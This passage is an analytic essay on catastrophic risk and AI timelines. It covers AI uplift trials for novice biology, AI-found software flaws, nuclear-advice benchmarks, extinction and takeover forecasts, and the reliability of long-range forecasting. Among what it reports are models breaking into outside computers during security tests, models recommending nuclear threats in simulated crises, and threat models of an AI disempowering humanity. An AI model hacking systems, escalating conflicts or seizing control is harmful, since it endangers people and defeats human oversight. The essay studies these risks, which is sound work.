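Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested that kind of help directly. In summer 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Participants received training only in safety and how to use AI. The three main tasks were to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus, which together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half the participants could use the internet, and the others could also use the leading AI models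 of the time, without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. People with AI got further through almost every stage of the work. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

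*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, and suggests that bad advice explains part of the poor result. In the DNA task, only 29 people in the AI group had used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Manual skill had looked like the main obstacle because the original trial's count of people who asked for the right materials was 56. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes behind the failures. If all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have finished the task, twice the actual number. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who spotted the right pieces may also have been better in the laboratory.

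The trial made forecasters slightly less worried. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists before the results came out. Their median guess was that 27% of the AI group would complete the main tasks, and the virologists guessed 40%. Among those who answered again after seeing the results, the median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They put the risk at 0.7% if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful.

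These forecasters started from 0.3% even though o3 had already matched the virologists. They were a different group from the 2025 experts, and their definition of an outbreak was slightly broader. Still, the comparison suggests that passing the test moved opinion much less than the experts had expected. The present risk is probably closer to 0.3% than to 1.5%, though no published trial has yet repeated the experiment with 2026 models.

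Most such epidemics would be far too small to end civilisation. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models attacks by one person acting alone. If AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped substantially with planning an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The paper equates this with about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of roughly two million deaths per epidemic, and Covid killed several times that number.

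One can extend the estimate from epidemics to extinction by applying the fivefold rise to the 2022 tournament's extinction forecasts for engineered pathogens. The biorisk experts' forecast of 1% by 2100 is about 0.013% a year, so a fivefold rise would add 0.05 percentage points a year. The superforecasters' forecast was 0.01% by 2100, so the same rise would add only 0.0005 points a year. AI might therefore have increased the background risk by more than half or hardly at all, depending on which group's forecast one uses.

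The calculation assumes that the danger of extinction rises in proportion to the danger of an epidemic. AI help for novices would probably add mostly smaller outbreaks of known diseases. Experts with the same help could matter more, because they might design something worse than nature has produced. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase* reports that Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity specialist at King's College London, considers organisations that already have laboratories and trained staff the more immediate concern. It also reports that in September Anthropic disclosed five cases in which researchers had tried to use its models for potentially dangerous work on viruses or toxins. One involved plans to adapt bird flu to mammals. Legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so the requests alone do not show what the researchers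 intended.

There is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*. For now, the risk comes from people who use AI.

### Cyber attacks and nuclear weapons

In October 2026, governments and companies rushed to repair two critical flaws that AI had helped to find in widely used software (Reid, 2026, in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*). One was in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. Several governments took official websites offline until they could fix the flaw. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* says there were no reports of anyone using it in a successful attack.

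In this case defenders found the flaw first, but an attacker with the same tools could have found it and kept it secret. Current systems can also carry out attacks, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' computers during security tests. People could probably rebuild after even a very destructive cyber attack. The more serious danger is that an attack would worsen another threat, for instance by disabling a country's missile warning system during a crisis. There is no good estimate of how much this adds to the yearly hazard.

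AI could also influence nuclear decisions through the advice it gives. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will stay in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, but their staff may still ask a model to assess a threat or suggest options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 expert-written scenarios. About half were crises in which a nuclear-armed state had to decide how far to escalate. The researchers repeated every question five times with the options in random order, and sometimes changed the country or added a sentence saying that the country's survival was at stake.

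In the crises, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers. Nearly all of these were threats. Google's Gemini recommended actual use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it also recommended no escalation more often than any other model. The five answers to each crisis question all agreed for only 43% of the questions, so a leader who asked again might get different advice.

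Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Large-scale nuclear attacks were rare but occurred. Models under pressure sometimes reduced the violence, but none gave way or withdrew. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply.

The models faced no real consequences in Payne's games, and each game ended with a winner, which may have made the models more likely to keep fighting. But human players in war games don't face real consequences either, and Payne cites an earlier experiment in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. Relying on models' advice would therefore probably make nuclear war somewhat more likely. How much more likely depends mainly on how far leaders would rely on that advice, which these experiments cannot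 measure.

### How AI could lower the risk

The best estimates of how much precautions would help come from the same 2025 study of epidemics. The experts considered a future in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, and put the yearly risk at 1.25%. They then assumed that AI companies would keep their best models private and make their safety restrictions hard to evade, and that firms selling synthetic DNA would have to check customers and orders. With both precautions in place, the median forecast fell to 0.4%, close to their baseline forecast.

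Controlling orders for synthetic DNA is easier than keeping AI models private, because several companies already publish capable models that anyone can download and alter. The United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a *Science* headline listed by Homeland Security Newswire.

AI could also make an outbreak easier to control. In October the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in support from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab's first aims are to detect new threats earlier and speed up vaccines and treatments (The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*). It has no results yet. Another £130 million will pay for AI to defend important computer systems and find their weaknesses.

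Laboratory work is further along. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes work by Stanford University and the Arc Institute in which AI designed complete genomes for viruses that attack bacteria, and sixteen of the designs worked. Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* reports that a Californian laboratory has since claimed to have given a patient an AI-made virus for an infection that antibiotics could not treat. Such treatments could save many lives, but resistant bacteria were never likely to end civilisation, and someone could use similar methods to design a harmful virus.

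In a nuclear crisis, AI could read far more reports than human staff have time for, which might prevent a false alarm from starting a war. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) mentions this advantage in speed and volume but adds that judging an enemy's intentions takes human insight.

Attackers may benefit from new AI sooner than defenders do. One person can misuse a new model on the day it comes out, whereas a vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. The background risk could therefore rise for some years as AI improves, then fall once defences catch up. If advanced AI arrives soon, most of the wait for it would be during those years of higher risk.

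### Could advanced AI end civilisation?

Transition risk is the chance that the arrival of advanced AI itself ends in disaster. It affects whether anyone would be glad of the result, but not which event comes first, since an AI that destroys its makers still counts as AI arriving first.

The estimates in the next table come from Hadshar, except for the one from Metaculus. They mostly describe different events.

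| Who | Event | Condition | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | None | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | The same | None | 3% |
| Superforecasters, follow-up survey | Extinction by 2100 | AGI by 2070 | 1% |
| AI experts, follow-up survey | Extinction by 2100 | AGI by 2070 | 6% |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | Extinction within five years of AGI | AGI arrives | 1% |
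| Carlsmith | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070 | None | 5% |
| Ord, 2020 | AI causes an existential catastrophe within a century | None | 10% |

Estimates vary more widely than this list shows. The forecaster discussed below put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 50%. Hadshar also cites Fodor's estimate of 0.0005% by 2120, one-20,000th of Ord's.

The estimates differ partly because they cover different events. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction and irreversible collapse from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps comfortably, but can never again influence where their civilisation is going. Ord's and Carlsmith's figures include disempowerment, but the extinction forecasts do not. Neither disempowerment nor the permanent tyranny in Ord's definition counts as loss of civilisation here.

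The estimated risk also depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. Given AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' chance of extinction was 1% by 2100 but 3% by 2200, so two-thirds of the risk fell more than 30 years after AGI arrived. The Metaculus forecast covers only the first five years after AGI and would miss any later disaster. Its forecasters also gain no points by allowing for extinction, as with their dates for AI. On a related question, they expect 8.8 billion people to be alive five years after AGI, with a 25% chance of fewer than 8.4 billion, which is about today's population.

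Assuming that advanced AI arrives changes the superforecasters' estimates the most. Those who answered the follow-up survey had given a 0.225% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. Assuming AGI by 2070 raised this more than fourfold, to 1%, and assuming transformative AI had the same effect. If most of the danger lies in futures with AGI by 2070, these answers imply that the superforecasters saw less than a 25% chance of AGI by that date. Someone who shares their view of the danger but now expects AGI around 2030 would put the risk near 1%.

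The rise is harder to interpret because the follow-up question was about the chance of human extinction after AGI and didn't require AI to be the cause. The superforecasters' earlier forecast for extinction from all causes was also 1%, so some of the fourfold rise may have come from counting nuclear war and pandemics as well.

When the definitions match, the experts' 3% is still eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. In the tournament's written arguments, sceptics thought that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little from hunting them down. They also expected people to fight back and to keep machines away from critical systems. Those who were more worried replied that an AI would have many possible methods, including engineered diseases, and might need to succeed only once. They expected businesses and governments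 to hand over control to AI because it would be efficient.

The break-ins of 2026 count against the idea that companies will reliably contain their systems, but they provide little evidence about whether a machine could kill people on remote islands. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar distinction. They give no probability, but argue that each step from a first failure to a permanent catastrophe needs its own evidence.

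The forecasts also suggested that AI catastrophes would be unusually hard to survive. The experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, a quarter of the 12% they gave for an AI catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity. The superforecasters' extinction estimate was almost a fifth of their catastrophe estimate for AI, but only 2% of it for nuclear weapons. A hostile AI could pursue survivors, unlike a nuclear winter. On this reasoning, AI could be a minor contributor to the chance of a global catastrophe and still be the largest contributor to the chance of extinction.

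Forecasters attribute a fairly large share of the risk of global catastrophe to AI. In March 2025, forecasters in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) gave a 30% chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurred, would come from an AI failure. The tournament superforecasters' answers imply a chance of about 25%.

### Does the arrival date matter?

Few people say how transition risk depends on when AI arrives. One forecaster who did so, some time before 2025, gave these chances of an existential catastrophe from AI:

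| AGI arrives | Chance that it arrives then | Chance of catastrophe if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% |
| 2025–2030 | 8% | 60% |
| 2030–2040 | 28% | 55% |
| 2040–2060 | 25% | 50% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% |

Weighting each risk by the chance of arrival in that period gives about 50% overall. The forecaster called the numbers a very rough translation of intuitions, so they are mainly of historical interest. The way the risk varies with arrival date came from an argument about alignment. If alignment turns out to be easy, extra time makes little difference. If it needs hard technical work, extra years help because the field can grow and researchers can learn more. Extra years might also let governments coordinate, but by then the leading developers could be less concerned about safety than today's.

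A delay of similar length roughly halved the risk in Froolow's model, while this forecaster's estimate fell by less than a third. Neither result is based on observation, and both depend on people using the extra time well.

The first period has now passed, but removing it leaves the overall figure at 50% because it had so little weight. The expected date of AGI matters more. The forecaster gave AGI only a 9% chance of arriving before 2030. Someone who now thinks that almost certain, but accepts the other judgements, would put the risk at 60%.

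### When faster progress also raises the hazard

In the earlier case, a 12-year median wait and a background risk of 0.09% a year gave a 1.5% chance that civilisation is lost first. Suppose AI progress doubles in speed, which cuts the median wait to six years but also gives more people access to dangerous biology.

There are two ways to estimate the higher risk. The biorisk experts' forecast, multiplied by five, added 0.05 points and would bring the total to 0.14% a year. Alternatively, one can multiply Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics, about 0.034% a year, by five, which would bring the total to about 0.23%. (Ord may already have allowed for some help from AI, in which case this counts it twice.)

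| Median wait for AI | Background risk per year | Chance of loss first |
|---|---|---|
| 12 years | 0.09% | 1.5% |
| 6 years | 0.09% | 0.8% |
| 6 years | 0.14% | 1.2% |
| 6 years | 0.23% | 1.9% |
| 12 years | 0.23% | 3.8% |

With the experts' figure, the chance that civilisation is lost first falls from 1.5% to 1.2%, because the shorter wait more than offsets the higher risk. With Ord's figure, the risk increases enough to raise that chance to 1.9%. Doubling the background risk exactly cancels the effect of halving the wait.

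The last row shows the result if the danger does not depend on how fast AI progresses. AI models that can help with dangerous biology may already exist, and slower progress would not remove them. The background risk would then be 0.23% at either speed, and halving the wait would cut the chance that civilisation is lost first from 3.8% to 1.9%. Faster progress raises that chance only if it more than doubles the yearly danger, for example because companies release models before anyone has built defences, or because rival governments come closer to war.

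## How far can such long-range forecasts be trusted?

Almost every hazard and arrival date used so far is a judgement about an event that has not happened. Many of the hazards come from the 2022 tournament. Its participants also answered short-range questions, some of which had known answers by mid-2025, so the organisers could check those forecasts.

### The 2022 tournament after three years

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Three of them concerned the best AI scores on tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long passages). Another asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group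 had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Better language models explain all four results, so the forecasters made something more like one large mistake than four separate ones. That mistake is still a good reason to expect advanced AI sooner than the superforecasters did in 2022.

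Participants made the opposite mistake about green technology and overestimated its progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. Hydrogen and carbon capture need large physical plants, which take longer to improve than software. Merger needs surgery or brain scanning, so it may be more like these technologies than like language models, though two examples are weak evidence.

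Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants were no more accurate than two simple rules, always predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of all the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it was no more accurate than extending the trend. This gives some support to predicting when advanced AI will arrive by extending trend lines, at least over two or three years.

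The institute also found that the correlations between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The check therefore does not show which is the better estimate of extinction from AI, the superforecasters' 0.38% or the experts' 3%. More questions come due in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

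### Old predictions of human-level AI

People have been predicting human-level AI for much longer than three years. In 1965 the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. His prediction failed, as did Good's prediction of an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' dates resembled those of non-experts, and predictions that had already failed resembled those still open. This is a poor record, but most of the predictions came from individuals who had chosen to publish a date, and people who think nobody can know are less likely to publish one.

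Surveys avoid some of this selection, and their forecasts have not stayed a fixed number of years away. According to Grace and colleagues, AI researchers put high-level machine intelligence 45 years away in 2016, 37 years away in 2022 and 24 years away in 2023. Yet for 15 of the 18 specific tasks in the 2016 survey, researchers gave later dates in the later surveys, even though their date for machines doing every task had moved earlier.

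Long-range forecasts on other subjects might show how accuracy falls with time, but they are hard to grade. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that many old forecasts were too vague to mark right or wrong. Others were precise, but the data needed to check them was missing or unreliable. Open Philanthropy commissioned a study of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and its results were also hard to learn from.

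Forecasting websites have clearer questions, but their long-range questions are probably easier than their short-range ones. That would explain why the blogger niplav found almost no correlation between how far ahead a forecast looked and its accuracy on Metaculus and a similar site, PredictionBook, even though forecasts made long before a question closed were generally less accurate than later ones on the same question. A good average score on long-range questions is therefore weak evidence that forecasters can answer a hard one, such as when AI will match people.

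### Forecasts that waited 25 years

*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) is the best test of forecasts over decades. Philip Tetlock had collected forecasts from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups judged whether each of 21 countries or other actors would declare that it had nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about secession and border changes. These things all change slowly, so the forecasters had a reasonable chance of success. The researchers left out countries such as Iceland, which nobody expected to build a bomb.

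They graded each answer by its Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

On nuclear weapons, the specialists averaged 0.034 and the others 0.057. The specialists also beat a rule that always gave the true average frequency of such events, a figure nobody could have known at the time. When specialists thought a country more likely than not to declare a weapon, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. On borders, specialists had no advantage, scoring 0.097 against 0.092. Accuracy fell on both subjects as forecasts extended further into the future, but errors grew about two and a half times as fast for borders. By extending the curves, the researchers estimated that a little after 50 years, border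 forecasts would become no better than always saying 50%.

The study was small and hurried. Four people in 1988 and 11 in 1997 counted as nuclear specialists, largely based on how they described their own work, and they spent about a minute on each country. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status. The response scale had no option between zero and 10%, and 65% of answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues admit all this and present the result only as evidence that long-range skill can exist.

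Forecasting AI could be like forecasting either subject. Nuclear specialists knew which countries had weapons programmes and what obstacles they faced, and they understood the engineering well. People forecasting AI two years ahead have similar information about budgets, chips and test scores. Forecasters have nothing comparable for predicting what will happen if present methods fail, and the chance of very late arrival depends mostly on what happens in that case.

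The 1997 group also forecast the use of nuclear weapons in combat over periods of up to a century. These are the group's average answers and the constant yearly hazard each implies.

| Period | Specialists | Implied yearly hazard | Others | Implied yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 0.51% | 13% | 1.39% |
| 25 years | 11% | 0.47% | 18% | 0.79% |
| 50 years | 29% | 0.68% | 30% | 0.71% |
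| 100 years | 40% | 0.51% | 42% | 0.54% |

The specialists' answers fit a fairly steady yearly hazard. The hazard implied by the others' answers falls by more than half between the first row and the last, probably in part because people stay too close to their first answer when the period gets longer. Averaging the answers of people who disagree also produces some of the fall. A yearly hazard calculated from a century-long forecast can therefore be much lower than the one the same people would give for the next ten years.

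### How the question changes the answer

In the AI Impacts survey, the forecast date for machines that can do every occupation was 69 years later than the date for machines that can do every task. The researchers told people to assume that science would continue undisturbed when they asked about tasks, but not when they asked about occupations. Before asking about all occupations, they also had people predict when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Both differences would tend to make the date for occupations later, but it is hard to believe that they account for the full 69 years.

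In a cleaner experiment, the survey asked half the respondents how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. It asked the other half for the chance that the milestone would happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Someone with consistent beliefs would give answers that imply the same dates either way. But for high-level machine intelligence, the 50% point was 17 years away when respondents were asked for years and 34 years away when they were asked for probabilities. Asking for probabilities also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022.

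Differences this large affect the odds of which comes first. If AI has a constant chance of arriving each year, the background risk of losing civilisation is 0.09% a year, and there is no closing date, then a median wait of 17 years for AI gives a 2.2% chance that civilisation is lost first. A median wait of 34 years gives 4.2%, and the 93-year wait for full automation gives 10.8%. Estimates based on the same survey can therefore differ by a factor of about five, even without any disagreement about the risk of nuclear war or pandemics.

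Wording may also affect who answers. The researchers invited about 20,000 people, and 2,778 took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought they promoted the idea that AI threatens human existence. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but people of the same nationality or specialism can still differ in how they feel about such questions.

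The largest known effect concerns very small probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, it showed people from the same sample examples of low-probability events and asked for odds instead of percentages. The estimates fell from one in 20 to about one in 20 million. The institute changed two things at once, so the examples may have mattered as much as the switch to odds. One of its employees, speaking personally, was surprised by the size of the effect and thought it would be smaller for experts and superforecasters.

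Format also changes how people read a risk. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find "1 in 20" more alarming than "5%". This could hardly explain a millionfold difference, though someone who finds odds alarming might choose smaller ones to express the same worry. It seems more likely that most of the graduates had no settled estimate and used each format to say "unlikely". On a percentage scale, 1% or 5% looks like a low answer, whereas odds have no obvious lower limit.

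The paper recommends expressing risks below 1% as frequencies with the same denominator, because readers are bad at comparing "1 in 200" with "1 in 5,000". Forecasters can also check their own estimates this way. Someone who says 0.1% can restate it as 100 in 100,000, and should reconsider the estimate if that looks absurdly high or low.

### Why extinction is hard to score

Rewards for accuracy can make people think harder, but they work badly for forecasts of extinction. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of extinction by 2100 is 10%. Under the Brier score, the penalty for honestly answering 10% is 0.01 if humanity survives, and there is no penalty for answering zero. If humanity does not survive, the penalty for answering zero is far larger, but nobody is left to impose it. The forecaster therefore gets the largest reward by answering zero, whatever they believe.

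A prediction market has the same defect. A ticket that pays $1 if humanity goes extinct is worthless because nobody would be left to collect. A ticket that pays $1 if humanity survives pays out whenever anyone is there to collect, so traders who cared only about money would price survival as if it were certain.

Forecasts of catastrophes that leave survivors can be scored, but only slowly. In 1997, nuclear specialists gave lower odds of war than other forecasters did, and they scored better because no war came. If there had been a war by 2007, their average Brier score would have been 0.85 and the others' 0.73 (lower is better). If the true chance of war over 25 years had been 18%, there would have been no war in 82 cases out of 100, and in those cases a forecaster who said 11% would have scored better than one who correctly said 18%. Tetlock and colleagues point out that history runs only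 once, so nobody can know whether the yearly risk after 1997 was 5% or a billion times smaller.

For such questions, they recommend a logarithmic score, which gives a penalty of −ln(f) when an event with forecast probability f happens. If a catastrophe occurs, the Brier score is almost the same for a forecast of 1% (0.98) as for one of 0.001% (almost exactly 1), whereas the logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 11.5. The larger penalty discourages people from dismissing a disaster too confidently, provided that some forecasters survive it.

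### Three remedies

The simplest remedy is to ask about earlier events that would make the disaster more likely. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* gives the example of a great-power war in the 2030s that kills at least 600 million people, and suggests that forecasting tournaments could track shorter-range events that might lead to it. The difficulty is choosing informative events. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find questions whose answers would change the interviewees' minds about the danger from AI, and produced 75 questions.

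For example, suppose someone puts the risk from AI at 3% and thinks a certain warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing by 2030. If it appears, their estimate rises to 9%, and if it does not, their estimate falls to 1.5%. The average of the two, weighted by probability, must still be 3%, but by 2030 the estimate will have either tripled or halved. Two people who disagree about the risk can agree on such a sign beforehand. Its appearance would not prove that 9% is correct, because the link between the sign and the disaster is itself a judgement. The results of the tournament's short-range questions did not narrow the disagreement about long-run risk, though the organisers had not chosen all those questions for that purpose.

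The second remedy is reciprocal scoring, which rewarded the tournament's participants for predicting one another's forecasts. The organisers hoped this would require participants to understand the other side's arguments.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that forecasters who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction risk. Among superforecasters, the best fifth on this measure put the risk from all causes at 0.4% and the worst fifth at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that the people who best understood their opponents' arguments gave the lower estimates.

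A less flattering explanation is that people often assume others think as they do. The superforecasters' median was 1%, so someone who believed 0.4% and assumed everybody else agreed would score fairly well, while someone who did the same with 32% would score badly, whether or not they understood the arguments. Hadshar adds that the superforecasters' lead came from predicting one another, which may only show that they belong to a small community whose members talk a lot. They were no better than the experts at predicting the experts. Some evidence suggests that people with high reciprocal scores also forecast well over short periods, but nobody yet knows whether that holds over decades.

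The third remedy is to pay the pessimist in advance. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030. He can spend the money before any disaster, so he can gain from the bet if he is right.

Such a bet is also a loan. Repaying double after 13 years amounts to interest of about 5.5% a year above inflation. Anyone who could borrow from a bank at a lower rate would do better there, because a bank loan would also go unpaid if the world ended. The method is also too imprecise to measure small risks. A yearly risk of 0.09% should add about nine cents a year to the fair interest on a $100 loan, far less than ordinary doubts about repayment would add. A bet paid in advance can show that someone sincerely holds an extreme view, but no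 series of these bets is long enough to show whether such people forecast well.

### Wrong numbers and wrong models

One can test how much inputs such as the median date for AI or the yearly hazard matter by changing them. But this will not reveal errors in the model that combines them, which may wrongly assume that hazards are constant or that the two events do not share a cause. In Froolow's race, changing the model to include the order of events cut the estimated risk by about a third.

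Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, go further. They argue that a calculated risk is really the risk if the whole argument behind it is sound. The theory, the model or the arithmetic could contain a mistake, and a tiny estimate means little if a mistake is much more likely than the disaster. They used safety estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case. If q is the chance that the argument is flawed, then

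overall risk = (1 − q) × calculated risk + q × risk if the argument is flawed.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the method used here for comparing AI with the loss of civilisation is badly wrong, and that in that case the chance of civilisation being lost first is 20%. Allowing for this raises an estimate of 1.5% to about 3.4%. It raises the lowest estimate given earlier, about one in 5,800, more than a hundredfold, to 2%. Very small estimates are therefore not credible without this adjustment, even if their inputs were chosen carefully.

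The ranking of the outcomes is much more reliable. If there is a one-fifth chance of no AI before 2100, and a median wait of 12 years otherwise, the background risk would have to be about 3.6% a year for the loss of civilisation to be as likely as AI to come first. That is 40 times the figure derived from Ord, and civilisation's survival since 1945 is strong evidence against a rate that high. Even if the chance of no AI this century were one-half, the background risk would have to be about 1.3% a year, or 15 times the Ord-derived figure.

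A flaw in the model would also have to be extreme to reverse this ranking. Under the one-fifth assumption and Ord's figure, the chance of a flaw would have to exceed 40%, even if such a flaw meant that civilisation was certain to be lost first. AI also ranks above merger whether merger's chance of coming first is about 11%, as in Sandberg's model, or 0.5%, as in the Metaculus forecast. But the estimates for merger first and loss first overlap, so neither can be confidently ranked above the other.

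## How should a timing judgement be built and compared with another?

Estimating the chance that civilisation is lost first involves several choices. Making them in a fixed order and writing each one down lets other people see where they would have chosen differently. A workable order is to define the events and the closing date, deal with hidden conditions, write out the probability distribution for AI's arrival, set a yearly hazard for the loss of civilisation, allow for dependence between the two, calculate, and then vary each input.

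### Events and conditions

*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80,000 Hours, 2026) lists 14 mistakes that Ord often sees. Two concern the choice of event. People forecast very different things under the same name, and they assume that different abilities will arrive together. Ord's example is a system that can prove new theorems but cannot run a café at a profit. Ten years ago, he would have expected any system that could prove the theorems to be able to run the café too. Advanced AI has to do nearly all cognitive work, so it must be able to do both. The calculations below cover the 74 years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2100.

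The formula accounts separately for the loss of civilisation, so the AI forecast should assume that civilisation survives. It must still allow for anything else that could delay AI, such as treaties, crashes and wars from which people recover.

Many forecasts leave these delays out, a mistake Ord calls forecasting "could" instead of "will". In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, he complains that someone who predicts only when companies could build AI can never be proved wrong, because they can blame any pause for the error. He thinks there is at least a 10% chance that a decision not to build it will prevent its arrival by 2040. Suppose a forecaster's median date for when companies could build advanced AI is 2030, and they assume a constant hazard. That implies a 91% chance that companies could build it by the end of 2040. An independent 10% chance of a lasting ban lowers the chance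 that it will exist by then to 82%.

Forecasts of disaster can also depend on an unstated condition. Someone may give a low chance of a terrible pandemic by 2100 because they think the danger is small, or because they expect AI to transform the world first. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, corrected the 2022 tournament's pandemic forecasts for the second reason. He used participants' other answers to estimate how likely they thought the present world was to last, then raised their pandemic forecasts accordingly.

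The correction can be large. A 1% chance of extinction by 2100 is a risk of about 0.014% a year if the danger lasts for the whole period. If the forecaster meant a 1% chance of extinction before AI arrives, and their median wait for AI is 12 years, the risk is about 0.06% a year.

### The whole distribution for AI

Ord also warns against the mistake of using a single date and ignoring the uncertainty around it. His own median is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from about three years to more than a century. Even Kokotajlo, who is known for early dates, had a wide range in July. According to Ord, he gave a 10% chance of arrival within nine months, a median of four years and a 10% chance of arrival after 2040.

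A constant hazard does not fit Ord's view well. With a 12-year median, it gives a 16% chance of arrival within three years and only a 0.3% chance of a wait longer than a century, whereas Ord gives roughly 10% to each. A closer approximation puts 10% before year 3, 40% between years 3 and 12, 40% between years 12 and 100, and 10% after year 100. If arrival becomes less likely from year to year within the two middle periods, civilisation is exposed for about 26 years on average before AI arrives or the century ends, compared with 17 years under the constant hazard. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, this raises the chance that civilisation is lost first from 1.7% to 2.5%.

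The uncertainty is wide partly because nobody knows how much remains to be done. Ord warns against treating the current benchmark as the last one and against extending a trend that has no clear endpoint. There is no agreed threshold at which METR's time horizons would amount to advanced AI. Suppose it lies somewhere between a month and ten years of work. Ten years is about 120 times as long as a month, or seven doublings, which take two and a half years at a doubling time of 131 days and four years at seven months. Not knowing the threshold therefore adds only a few years of uncertainty if the trend continues. A delay of decades requires the trend to slow sharply, or the tests to leave out some ability that turns out to be essential.

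A forecast should explain separately why AI might arrive very late. Wiblin told Ord he worried that people who model fast progress in detail give less thought to the late end of their forecasts. He also couldn't tell whether they gave late dates some probability because AI might be technically impossible until then or because a war might destroy civilisation. Ord doubted that they had said much about war.

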